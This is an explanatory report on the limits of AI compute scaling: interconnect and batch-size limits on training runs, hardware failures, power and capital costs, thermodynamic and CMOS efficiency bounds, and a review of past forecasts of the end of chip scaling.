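Epoch AI's *AI chips* also includes an index of how well chips run AI agents, which takes into account memory and the links between chips. By this index, capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Counting operations alone therefore misses growth that comes partly from the links.

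### When communication takes over

In the example of 4,096 GPUs, each step takes one second for arithmetic and 0.11 seconds for exchanging gradients. With ten times as many GPUs and 640 copies of the model, the arithmetic takes 0.1 seconds. But each GPU still holds the same part of the model and has to receive 11 gigabytes of gradients, so the exchange takes longer than the arithmetic.

Splitting the matrices more finely runs into a similar problem. Multiplying two d × d matrices takes d³ multiplications but involves only 3d² numbers. Halving d means each number is used in half as many multiplications. An H100 already needs d to be about 900 just to keep its arithmetic units supplied from its own memory.

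Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulator that searches for the best way to split a training run, and asked how large a three-month run could be. They counted a run as too large for efficient training when the GPUs fell below 80% of the speed that a single GPU can sustain. For ordinary dense models, in which every token uses all the parameters, they found these limits:

| Hardware and assumptions | Largest efficient run, in operations |
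|---|---|
| H100s in groups of eight | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| All H100s connected at NVLink speed | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| The same, with a tenth of the delay | 5 × 10³¹ |
| H100s in groups of eight, with batches that grow much faster | 3 × 10³³ |

The limit for the older A100 was slightly higher, at 3 × 10²⁸, because Nvidia sped up arithmetic more than the network when it moved to the H100.

A run can exceed these limits if its owner accepts that many GPUs will sit partly idle, but delay eventually makes it impossible. The layers have to run in order, and each step has to wait for the one before. With 100 layers, four successive matrix multiplications per layer and 9 microseconds for each, a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. Three months have room for 2.2 billion such steps. At 4 million tokens per step, the model can learn from 8.8 × 10¹⁵ tokens. By a common rule of thumb, a model should have one parameter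 for every 20 tokens, here 4.4 × 10¹⁴. Training takes six operations per parameter and token, so the largest possible run is

6 × 4.4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.8 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2 × 10³¹ operations

Training GPT-6 Astra took an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, about a twentieth of the first limit in the table. Our World in Data reports that the computation used to train notable models has grown 4.3-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, the largest run would reach 2 × 10²⁸ operations in late 2028 and 2 × 10³¹ in 2033. The starting point is uncertain because many of the newest leading models have no estimate.

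Current hardware has probably raised the first limit. Blackwell's arithmetic and links are each roughly twice as fast as the H100's, so the balance between them has hardly changed. But NVLink now connects 72 GPUs instead of eight, which moves the system partway towards the table's second row.

*MLSYSIM* (2026) separates the bandwidth that a network's layout provides from the communication that a training method requires. It also finds that reading the training text does not limit training, because this usually takes less than a megabyte per second. Its network model leaves out moment-to-moment changes in congestion, so real clusters may perform worse than it predicts.

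### Batches that are too large

The two estimates for H100s in groups of eight differ by a factor of more than 100,000 solely because of the batch size, the number of tokens per step. A larger batch gives more GPUs something to do at once. It also makes the gradient more accurate, but with diminishing returns. By an approximation that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use, the progress made in one step is

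maximum progress / (1 + B / b)

where b is the batch size and B the critical batch size, which depends on how noisy the gradients are. A batch of size B achieves half the maximum. Doubling it doubles the work but raises the progress to only two-thirds, a gain of a third. Ten times the batch achieves 91%.

The critical batch size grows as models improve, since their remaining errors are subtler and take more examples to detect. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that it grows with the sixth root of training computation, so a run 100 times as large could use batches 2.2 times as large. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek had measured something closer to the cube root, which would allow batches 4.6 times as large. The largest possible run depends on the square of the batch size, and a larger run allows larger batches, so this modest difference changes the largest possible run by five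 orders of magnitude.

The limit of 2 × 10²⁸ is therefore best read as a constraint of current methods, not a physical barrier. Companies could also exceed it by using wider models with fewer layers, or by synchronising the copies less often. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method of 2023, for example, lets each copy take hundreds of steps between exchanges.

### Failures

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that GPUs never fail. But in a synchronised step, every GPU waits for the slowest, and Rojas notes that one interrupted link can stall thousands of them. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). That is one every 3.1 hours, or one for every 5.8 years of GPU operation. If the rate per GPU stays the same, doubling the number of GPUs halves the time between interruptions.

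To limit the work lost to interruptions, operators regularly save the state of the model. If saving takes time S and interruptions come M apart on average, saving every t takes up a share S/t of the time, and each interruption loses about t/2 of work. The total share of time lost is smallest when t = √(2SM), and is then √(2S/M).

| GPUs | Time between interruptions | Time lost if saving takes 10 s | If saving takes 1 s |
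|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 4% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 10% | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | 3 minutes | 33% | 10% |

These losses don't include restart time. If each restart took three minutes, a job on a million GPUs would make almost no progress. Systems of that size need to replace a failed part while the rest keep working, for example by dropping one copy of the model for a few steps. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph thought these problems were difficult but probably manageable.

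### Electricity and money

In November 2026, Epoch AI described SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the world's largest AI data centre. According to Epoch AI, the largest a few months earlier was Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which had about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity, capital costs of $35 billion and the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. That is about $50,000 and 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

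Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continues and performance per watt keeps doubling every 1.57 years, as it has for the best GPUs, the power needed by the largest site would double about every 11 months, growing from 1 gigawatt to 10 in about three years.

A run of 2 × 10²⁸ operations on H100s would need a site that draws about 10 gigawatts. Finishing in three months would take 6.3 million chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and drawing 1.6 kilowatts, as at New Carlisle. Newer chips would need less power. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that a run of 10³⁰ operations would cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices, so a run of 2 × 10²⁸ would cost more than $20 billion. Electricity and money are therefore likely to limit training runs at least as soon as data movement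 does, and long before runs reach the delay limit of 2 × 10³¹ operations.

The industry is also approaching limits on spending. Capital expenditure on AI is near $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI argues that building computing capacity any faster would take "dramatic economic changes". In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, the companies would have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings to keep expanding.

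### Was the industry forced to build larger systems?

According to a common account, engineers ran out of ways to shrink transistors and had to build larger machines instead. MIT Technology Review's *The Download* (2026), for example, says that easy progress toward smaller transistors has stalled and that the industry is turning to "brute force".

Slowing growth in transistor density does not explain the move to larger systems well, because the move began before the slowdown. In 1997, when density was still doubling on schedule, the American supercomputer ASCI Red had more than 9,000 Intel processors. The computation used to train AI models has also grown 4.3-fold a year since 2010, including the years when chips were improving quickly. Even with density growing 1.41-fold a year, developers needed about another threefold increase each year from other sources.

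If transistor density had doubled every two years, it would have grown eightfold from 2020 to 2026. TSMC's actual gain from N5 to N2 was about 1.7-fold, so by this rough calculation density is behind that pace by a factor of nearly five. AI computing capacity has recently been growing fivefold in less than two years. Even if each GPU had improved by the full missing factor, GPT-6 Astra would still have needed about 25,000 GPUs instead of 120,000.

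Demand explains much of the rest of the move to larger systems. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A company with that much demand would probably buy more chips even if each one still improved at the pace of Moore's law. Cheaper transistors might even lead it to buy more, because more uses of AI would be worth their cost.

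The word "forced" better describes the design of each product, because a designer whose die already fills the reticle has to add another die to get many more transistors. Physical limits have also slowed progress in density, so the same computing power now takes more silicon, electricity and network equipment than it otherwise would. This makes large systems more expensive, but companies chose to build them because they expected the results to be worth the money.

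### If size grows and efficiency doesn't

For an industry that keeps adding computing capacity,

growth in spending = growth in computing / growth in performance per dollar

and the same holds for electricity and performance per watt. If computing capacity grew 2.5-fold a year for five more years, it would increase 98-fold. The table starts from spending of $1 trillion a year and an assumed power use of 20 gigawatts, in line with Epoch AI's estimate of tens of gigawatts for AI worldwide.

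| After five years | Spending per year | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency improves at its recent pace | $13 trillion | 210 gigawatts |
| Efficiency stays the same | $98 trillion | 2,000 gigawatts |

World economic output is about $120 trillion a year, and the world uses about 3,500 gigawatts of electricity on average. The first row is hardly plausible, and the second is clearly impossible. Growth in computing capacity will have to slow well before five years have passed unless efficiency improves faster than it has.

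How much the growth of computing capacity slows depends on how fast performance per dollar improves. Suppose that spending eventually grows by 10% a year. If performance per dollar still rose by 49% a year, computing capacity would double every 17 months. If performance per dollar stopped improving, capacity would double every seven years.

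## How far chips are from the limits of thermodynamics

Growth in computing capacity increasingly depends on how many operations a chip can do with each joule. Many of the limits described so far apply only to particular devices. The 60 mV rule, for example, applies to transistors that switch by raising and lowering a thermal barrier, and another kind of switch might avoid it. Physics also limits every computer, whatever it is made of. Today's chips are far from these limits, but much closer to the limit of CMOS technology.

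### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM showed that erasing information releases heat. Erasing a memory cell that is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1 means setting it to 0 in either case.

1. Entropy is k × ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant and W the number of equally likely states. Before the erasure the cell has two possible states, and afterwards it has one. Its entropy falls by k ln 2.
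2. By the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of the cell and its surroundings can't fall. The entropy of the surroundings therefore has to rise by at least k ln 2.
3. Heat Q raises the entropy of surroundings at absolute temperature T by Q/T. So Q/T is at least k ln 2, and

Q ≥ kT ln 2

At 300 kelvins, roughly room temperature, the minimum is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. It doesn't depend on a device's size or material, and it applies only when information is lost. Changing a bit from a known 1 to a 0 has no minimum energy, because one state becomes another.

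### From one bit to one operation

Nvidia's H100 performs 989.4 trillion 16-bit operations per second at 700 watts, or 0.7 picojoules per operation. That is 250 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. The newer B200 performs 2,500 trillion operations per second at about 1,000 watts, as given earlier, so it uses 0.4 picojoules per operation, or 140 million times the minimum.

This comparison exaggerates the waste, because one operation erases many bits. A NAND gate erases information because it has two inputs and one output, so its inputs can't always be recovered from its output, and a multiplier contains hundreds of gates. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that a 16-bit multiplier has roughly 4,800 transistors and assumes that about 10% of a chip's transistors switch in each clock cycle. If 10% of the multiplier's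 transistors, or 480, switch during an operation and each switch erases one bit, the operation needs at least 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules. The H100 uses about 500,000 times as much and the B200 about 290,000 times.

Volkan Gurses's article *How far can we push computing?* (*MIT Technology Review*, October 2026) similarly puts today's chips less than six orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above Landauer's minimum, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026).

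### Why switches use more than the minimum

A switch that used only kT ln 2 would be useless. Random thermal motion carries a bit over an energy barrier of height E with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT), which is one half if E is kT ln 2. Consider a chip with 100 billion transistors, of which 10% switch in each cycle of a 2 GHz clock. It makes about 6 × 10²⁶ switches a year. To limit it to one error a year, the barrier has to be

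kT × ln(6 × 10²⁶) ≈ 62 kT ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules

Reliable switching takes about 90 times the energy of Landauer's bound. Real transistors need far more because they also charge wires and gates to a practical voltage. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes per cycle. If 10% of them switch in each cycle, each one that switches uses 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, or 17,000 times the bound. Ho and colleagues calculate that charging 240 nm of wire per switching transistor to about 1 volt would account for all of this energy.

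| Why an H100 operation costs more than erasing one bit | Factor |
|---|---|
| Transistors switched per operation | 14,800 |
| Reliability against thermal noise | 90 |
| Charging wires and gates | 190 |
| All together | about 250 million |

The multiplier itself needs about one-thirtieth of the 14,800 switches. The rest move data, control the calculation, or belong to circuits for other tasks and number formats.

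### The best that CMOS could do

Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient CMOS processors could become. They added the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging wires:

energy per operation = N × (Q + c × L × V²)

N is the number of switches per operation, Q is the energy of one switch, c is the wire capacitance per unit length, L is the length of wire per switch, and V is the supply voltage. The estimate is for four-bit operations.

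| Quantity | Today | Range in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Switches per four-bit operation | not given | 30 to 3,000 |
| Energy of one switch, without wires | not given | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| Wire capacitance per micrometre | 0.2 femtofarads | 0.02 to 0.2 femtofarads |
| Wire length per switch | about 240 nm | 12.5 to 190 nm |
| Supply voltage | about 0.7 volts | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

They drew random values from these ranges many times. The geometric mean of the results was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way. To compare this with the H100, which has no four-bit mode, they assumed that the energy per operation grows with the square of the number of bits. A 16-bit operation then uses 16 times as much energy as a four-bit one, and the limit is about 207 times the H100's efficiency. If efficiency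 doubles every 1.57 years, as it has for the best GPUs, chips would reach the limit in 2034, 12 years after the H100's release. At Koomey's slower rate of one doubling every 2.6 years, it would take until 2042.

The B200 can be compared directly because it has a four-bit mode. Without sparsity, it performs about 10¹³ four-bit operations per joule, so the central estimate leaves room for a 470-fold improvement. For 16-bit arithmetic, it leaves room for only about a 120-fold improvement. The results differ because switching from 16-bit to four-bit numbers makes the B200 four times as efficient, not 16 times as Ho and colleagues assume.

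Some of the ranges are optimistic. The shortest wire length assumes a gate 0.5 nm long, about a twentieth of the practical limit for silicon. At 0.1 volts, even a perfect transistor carries only 46 times as much current when on as when off, so leakage, which the model leaves out as negligible, would matter a great deal. Ho and colleagues cite work that puts the practical minimum at 0.5 volts.

A more cautious estimate assumes today's wire capacitance, a voltage of 0.5 volts and 180 nm of wire per switch, which is five times the gate pitch planned for the A2 generation. With 300 switches per operation, the middle of the range, the limit falls to 3.7 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule.

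| | Energy per four-bit operation | Improvement over the B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 10⁻¹³ joules | 1 |
| CMOS, cautious estimate | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules | 37 |
| CMOS, Ho and colleagues | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules | 470 |
| Landauer's bound for 30 erased bits | 8.6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules | 1.2 million |

The CMOS estimates apply only to digital chips that store information as electric charge, keep memory separate from logic, and lose the stored energy as heat at each switch. A machine that lacks one of these features could do better.

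### Colder chips

Landauer's bound is proportional to temperature, so a colder computer can erase bits with less energy. *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* (Amir, 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that works at −269 °C, about 4 kelvins. It stores information in a tiny whirlpool of current, and flipping it takes an estimated five times the physical minimum energy. At that temperature the minimum is about 4 × 10⁻²³ joules, 1/72 of the minimum at room temperature.

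Refrigeration cancels the whole advantage. To remove one joule of heat at that temperature and release it at 300 kelvins, even a perfect refrigerator needs 71 joules of work. The total is 72 joules with the original one included, so erasing a bit takes at least as much energy as it would at room temperature.

Cooling can still help, because today's chips are far above the bound. A practical refrigerator might need 500 joules of energy to remove each joule of heat. Flipping the superconducting bit would then take about 10⁻¹⁹ joules, still nearly 500 times less than one switch in the H100. But this is the energy for a single memory bit, without the wires and logic that a computer needs.

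### Computing without erasing

A computer can avoid Landauer's bound if it never erases information. An AND gate loses information because an output of 0 could come from three different pairs of inputs. A Toffoli gate can compute AND without this loss. It has three inputs and three outputs, passes the first two bits through unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third input is 0, the third output is the AND of the first two. Applying the gate twice restores the original inputs, so no information is lost. Toffoli gates are enough to build any logic circuit.

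A reversible circuit accumulates intermediate results, and erasing them would release the heat that reversibility avoids. In 1973, Charles Bennett of IBM showed how to remove them without erasing them. The computer calculates the answer, copies it, and then runs the calculation backwards until the intermediate results are gone. This takes about twice as many steps, plus memory to hold the intermediate results in the meantime. Bennett and Landauer concluded in *Limits of Computation* that there seems to be no minimum energy per logic step.

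A reversible chip also has to recover the energy stored in its wires. An ordinary chip connects a wire abruptly to the supply, which loses CV²/2 as heat, where C is the wire's capacitance. If the supply voltage instead rises steadily over a time t, the current is CV/t, and the heat released in a resistance R is

(CV/t)² × R × t = CV² × RC/t

If RC is 1 picosecond and the voltage rises over 100 picoseconds, the loss is 1% of CV², instead of the 50% lost when the voltage is applied all at once. But each gate has to wait for the one before it, so a chain of gates takes about a hundred times as long. Slowing the rise further eventually stops saving energy, because the transistors leak for longer during each operation. The chip also needs carefully matched signal delays and a power supply that can take the charge back.

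The loss of speed is expensive. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 in 2023 at $30,000 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000. If a reversible chip cost the same but ran at a tenth of the speed, matching one H100 would take ten of them, adding $270,000 in hardware to save at most $3,000 on electricity. To be worth buying, reversible chips would have to be much cheaper than ordinary ones or nearly as fast, unless electricity became so scarce that its availability mattered more than its price.

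Reversible computing is still in development. In September 2026, ASCII.jp's *捨てていた熱をリサイクル、31歳が挑むチップの再設計* profiled Hannah Earley, who is turning the idea into a working chip more than 50 years after it was proposed. Earley compares an ordinary chip to a car that races through a city and brakes at every junction. Physicists are still working out the minimum energy a reversible device must lose at a given speed. The talk *Fundamental Physics of Reversible Computing* reviewed the known relations between speed and heat, and was partly meant to recruit more physicists to work on the open problems.

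### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

Quantum mechanics limits speed even for a computer that erases nothing. A system with average energy E above its lowest possible energy needs at least a time of πħ/(2E) to change into a clearly distinguishable state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. A computer can therefore perform at most

2E / (πħ)

operations per second. In 2000 Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, applied this formula to a one-kilogram "ultimate laptop" with a volume of one litre. If all its mass were available as energy, E = mc² would be 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, enough for 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Dividing the energy among more gates makes each gate slower and leaves the total unchanged.

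The laptop's entropy limits its memory to about 10³¹ bits. Using all of them would require a temperature of about a billion degrees, and *Ultimate physical limits to computation* likens the laptop in that state to "a small piece of the Big Bang". Each bit could flip about 10¹⁹ times per second, or billions of times while light crossed the machine, so most of the work would have to run in parallel. Compressing the kilogram into a black hole would shorten the distances and make the computation fully serial. The machine would still perform the same number of operations per second, but with only 4 × 10¹⁶ bits.

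According to *Media Monitor*, Gurses's article puts the gap between current technology and the theoretical speed limit at roughly 35 orders of magnitude and calls it the least bridgeable of the four gaps it discusses. The H100's 10¹⁵ operations per second are 35 to 36 orders below Lloyd's limit. About 14 of these orders arise because Lloyd's limit includes the energy locked up in matter. The same formula allows 4 × 10³⁶ operations per second when applied only to the 700 joules an H100 uses in a second. Lloyd also attributes the gap to the very large number of particles that ordinary computers use to store each bit, a redundancy that makes them reliable and possible to manufacture.

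The quantum limit does not explain why clocks stopped getting faster. A bit with only the energy of Landauer's bound at room temperature could flip 1.7 × 10¹³ times per second, more than 9,000 times the H100's clock rate.

### Loose and tight limits

*Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) reviews limits in manufacturing, energy, physical space, design effort and algorithms. It distinguishes tight limits, which constrain real designs, from loose ones, which are too far away to guide them. Lloyd's limit is so loose that no chipmaker would have to change its plans if the limit were a million times lower.

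The opposite view is that distant limits show how much room remains. Bennett and Landauer called the known limits "terribly far away" from those of real technology, and Gurses's article argues that the gaps are worth exploring for both technology and basic science. Koomey also sees room for smaller logic switches, but thinks using that room will require changes in technology, organisation and business models.

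Both views are partly right. Landauer's bound shows that thermodynamics allows far more efficient computers, and it gives researchers a reason to drop the assumption that a computer has to erase its intermediate results. But a distant limit is not evidence that anyone can build a machine close to it. Lloyd warned that there is no guarantee of ever reaching such limits, and Markov points out that difficulties with new technologies may be signs of limits nobody has identified yet. Still, engineers have got around limits that once looked firm, for example by replacing the silicon dioxide under the gate with hafnium oxide.

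The CMOS estimates are far more useful for planning than Landauer's or Lloyd's limits, even though they are less certain. If AI computing capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, a 470-fold improvement in efficiency could keep electricity use from growing for less than seven years, and a 37-fold improvement for about four.

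## What forecasts of the end said and how they fared

Engineers and analysts have predicted for decades that transistors would stop shrinking, and many of their dates have passed. Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026), in *IEDM 2025 Round-Up*, write that improvements in scaling, power and cost have slowed to a crawl, but that the chip industry has "a long history of making naysayers look stupid". Forecasters have predicted when wire width, gate length, GPU speed and the size of AI training runs would reach their limits. A limit on one of these often doesn't limit the others, so each forecast has to be judged on the specific quantity it predicted.

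### Early barriers

One early barrier was the minimum thickness of the gate insulator. Chipmakers overcame it in 2007 by switching from silicon dioxide to hafnium oxide. According to EDACafe, the industry had already anticipated such insulators in its 1998 roadmap, along with the FinFET that Intel adopted in 2011.

The wavelength of light seemed to set another limit. ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2.0 2015 Edition Lithography* (2015) put the practical limit of one exposure with 193 nm light at a half-pitch of about 40 nm. The tightest wires in a published "22 nm" chip design had a half-pitch of 40 nm. Chipmakers then used extra processing steps to double the pattern density, which lowered the limit to 20 nm, and doubled the density again to reach 10 nm. Each doubling made production more expensive. EUV, the intended replacement, had been on industry roadmaps since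 2001, and IRDS (2020) reported that factories were "finally" using it in high volume.

No chipmaker has found a way around the third limit, leakage below the threshold voltage, in mass production. Dennard's 1974 paper had already identified it. Engineers could get past the first two limits by replacing a material and a printing method, but this one applies to every transistor that switches with a thermal barrier.

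### The roadmap's dates

The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS) is IEEE's successor to the ITRS. Its *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2022 Edition Lithography* (2022) gives a date for each half-pitch of the tightest wires on a logic chip. The table compares these dates with the 2015 dates.

| Half-pitch | 2015 edition | 2022 edition | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
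| 12 nm | 2019 | 2022 | TSMC's N3E reached 11.5 nm in late 2023 |
| 10 nm | 2021 | 2025 | TSMC's N2 of 2025 apparently keeps almost the same spacing as N3 |
| 8 nm | between 2021 and 2024 | 2028 | the date has reportedly slipped to 2033 |
| 6 nm | 2024 | not planned by 2037 | not reached |

Forecasts in 2015 put a half-pitch of 10 nm six years away, and forecasts in 2022 still put it three years away, so each year brought it only about five months closer on average. The 2015 ITRS roadmap also projected that factories might use High-NA machines from 2021, but Intel's first high-volume logic chips made with them came in 2026.

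Density can keep improving at the same pace even if finer wires arrive later. IRDS's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2023 Update Lithography & Patterning* (2023) projects that the area per device will shrink faster than the smallest printed features, because better layouts and self-aligned contacts let designers pack circuits more closely. For example, Intel made logic denser in its 18A process even though it relaxed its tightest wire pitch.

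But density growth has slowed as well, as the 2022 edition already implied it would. The edition gives each generation's gate pitch, metal pitch and number of transistor tiers. If the area per transistor is proportional to the product of the two pitches divided by the number of tiers, projected density grows 1.7-fold from 2022 to 2028, a rate of one doubling every 7.7 years. From 2028 to 2037 it grows 6.6-fold, or one doubling every 3.3 years.

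Almost all of that later growth comes from increasing the number of tiers from one to six. The smaller gate pitch adds only about 10%, and the metal pitch stays the same. The faster progress the roadmap projects for the 2030s therefore depends on making stacking work. IRDS warns that stacking would require the rate of EUV defects per exposed layer to fall about tenfold with each generation, many times faster than it has been falling. Stacked circuits also have to get rid of their heat.

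An early IRDS white paper put the end of conventional scaling at about 2024. Design & Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024* quotes the white paper's prediction that dies would keep getting cheaper until then through smaller gate pitches, metal pitches and cells. The white paper's forecast was that the channel length would stop shrinking near 12 nm and the gate pitch at 24 nm.

The predicted date was about right for cost. One analyst estimates that the cost per transistor still fell slightly through N3E, which reached volume production in late 2023, and began to rise with N2. The predicted channel length was also plausible, since it matches a recent simulation of the shortest practical silicon gate. The predicted gate pitch was much too small. The actual pitch is still about 45 nm, and imec plans to go no lower than 39 nm by 2038. The headline was also wrong, because the white paper predicted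 the end of only one way of shrinking CMOS circuits, and nanosheet chips are still CMOS.

### Epoch AI's ceiling for GPUs

In 2022 Epoch AI built a statistical model to predict when GPUs would stop getting faster. It used data on 1,948 GPUs released from 2006 to 2021. Starting from 21 possible features, the researchers chose two: the number of cores and the process size, meaning the number in the node name. They measured performance in FP32 operations per second, without the matrix units. Their fitted equation is

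log₁₀(performance) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 × log₁₀(process size)

The forecast then takes three steps:

1. The process size shrinks at its historical rate, halving every 4.76 years, until it reaches a physical limit. The researchers drew this limit at random from a distribution with a median of 1.5 nm, most of it between 0.7 and 3 nm.
2. Designers keep adding cores by using fewer transistors for each. This ends when a core can't do its work with fewer. In the data, the smallest number was about 600,000 transistors per core.
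3. After that, performance stays constant, because the model has no other source of growth.

The model's median date is 2030 for reaching the first limit and 2033 for the second. A hand calculation also gives 2030 for the first, since going from "5 nm" in 2022 to 1.5 nm takes 1.7 halvings, or about eight years. Across 1,000 simulations, performance levelled off between 2027 and 2035 at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second.

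One objection is that process size is only a label, so no law of physics stops a company from calling a later process "0.5 nm". Epoch AI acknowledged that process size "seems to be a made-up term", but gave three reasons for using it. In its data, the label had shrunk in step with the smallest real dimension of the transistor. That dimension was not clearly a better measure, since others might still shrink after it had stopped. And the dataset had too few FinFET GPUs for a reliable fit to real dimensions.

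This defence justifies using the label to describe past GPUs, but not applying an atomic limit to the label, because the forecast holds only if the label and the real dimension keep shrinking together until they reach that limit. Transistor density would have been a better variable because it is a physical quantity and estimates exist for most processes.

The number of cores alone explains 93.6% of the variation in performance, and adding process size raises this only to 95.0%. With the same number of cores, going from 5 nm to 0.7 nm would make a GPU only 2.2 times as fast. The two variables are correlated, so Epoch AI cautions against interpreting the coefficients as causal effects. Its results also depend on which GPUs it fits the equation to. For the median GPU, it estimated a ceiling of 3 × 10¹⁴ to 5 × 10¹⁵, higher than for the best GPUs. A physical limit should be the same for both,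 and the researchers trust the lower range more.

One of their reasons for leaving out die size rests on an arithmetic slip. They had the number of cores doubling every 2.70 years and the square of the process size, a proxy for area, halving every 3.23 years. Cores seemed to be multiplying faster than they shrank, so the core count had to reflect larger dies already. But if the process size halves every 4.76 years, its square halves every 2.38 years, which reverses the comparison.

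Current chips have entered the predicted range. AMD rates its MI300X accelerator of 2023 at 163 trillion FP32 operations per second, or 1.6 × 10¹⁴, and its MI355X of 2025 at 157 trillion. Nvidia's best gaming card went from 83 trillion in 2022 to 105 trillion in 2025, a doubling time of more than six years. On this measure, growth has slowed sharply, earlier than the model's median date. But transistors have not reached an atomic limit. Growth has slowed because designers have used the additional transistors for matrix units and memory, which the measure leaves out.

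Epoch AI's forecast excluded matrix units, the part of a GPU that matters for AI. Nvidia's H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second with its matrix units, which already put it at the top of the predicted range in 2022, the year of the forecast. The B200 can do 2,500 trillion. These operations use shorter numbers than FP32, but AI developers work with the shorter formats. Epoch AI stated clearly what it had measured and that it had left out stacked chips and other new designs. Its ceiling never applied to AI computing, but it may still prove right for FP32 arithmetic outside the matrix units.

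### A limit from memory bandwidth

In June 2023, Constantin asked what would happen to AI if Moore's law ended. In one of several scenarios, memory bandwidth would limit growth in the computation used to train the largest models to 3-fold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040. Constantin wrote that this scenario "looks like getting GPT-5 in 2040".

The reasoning starts from the time GPUs spend waiting for data. The largest training runs took about six months and used the GPUs' arithmetic units at most 60% of the time, so about two and a half months went to moving data to and from memory. Arithmetic had become 90,000 times as fast in 20 years, while DRAM bandwidth had grown only 30-fold. If bandwidth kept growing at that rate, it would rise 3.3-fold in the 7 years to 2030 and 18-fold in the 17 years to 2040. These factors nearly match the scenario's limits on computation, but Constantin was willing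 to let the time spent on memory double, which should have raised the limits to about 6-fold and 36-fold.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, 15 years ahead of the scenario. A company can give a product name to a model of any size, so the amount of computation is a better test, but it also shows faster growth than the scenario predicted. Constantin estimated that GPT-4 had taken 60 to 150 times as much computation as GPT-3, or about 2 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The highest estimate for GPT-6 Astra is 9.4 × 10²⁶, which is 20 to 50 times as much as for GPT-4. Unless that estimate is more than six times too high, computation has already passed the scenario's limit for 2030.

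The scenario failed for three reasons:

- Bandwidth adds up across GPUs. Each GPU reads its own memory, so ten times as many GPUs have ten times the total bandwidth. Constantin considered buying more GPUs but rejected it because of the time spent on memory, which is a limit on each GPU and not on the whole system.
- The amount of data per operation isn't fixed, because larger matrices and larger batches let a GPU use each number more often. Constantin mentioned in a footnote that the argument assumed a constant batch size.
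- AI chips use HBM, whose bandwidth has grown faster than that of ordinary DRAM. Nvidia's H100 of 2022 reads its memory at 3.35 terabytes per second, and Rubin, four years later, at up to 22. That is a 6.6-fold increase, twice what the scenario allowed by 2030.

Constantin listed several ways out, including stacked memory and algorithms that read memory less often. If these eased the bottleneck tenfold or more, Constantin expected computation to grow by two to three orders of magnitude by 2030. That alternative forecast has been much more accurate. The concern about memory was reasonable, since memory bandwidth still grows more slowly than arithmetic speed, but the mistake was to treat a bottleneck in one chip as a limit on the largest training run.

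The essay also predicted that silicon gates would reach a thermodynamic limit of 4 to 5 nm by 2030, although a footnote gave the gate length at the "3 nm" node as 16 to 18 nm. Gates would have had to shrink to less than a third of that length in seven years, after hardly shrinking for a decade.

### A forecast of plenty of room

Optimists have made mistakes too. Epoch AI cites a 2021 forecast by the writer Veedrac, who argued that transistor density could probably still grow 20- to 100-fold, depending on how well stacking worked. The forecast rested on three claims: density was still on its long-term trend, physics left much more room than people thought, and AI systems could become very large even if transistors stopped shrinking.

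The first claim described the past well but was a poor guide to the next few years, because TSMC's density gains had already begun to fall short.

The lower figure, 20-fold, came from reading the IRDS roadmap as a plan for about a billion transistors per square millimetre by 2028, compared with 50 million on Nvidia's GPUs at the time. Rubin has 336 billion transistors. Even if all of them were on its two compute dies, which together measure about 1,600 square millimetres, the density would be 210 million per square millimetre, about four times that of the earlier GPUs. Reaching a billion by 2028 would take almost another fivefold increase in two years.

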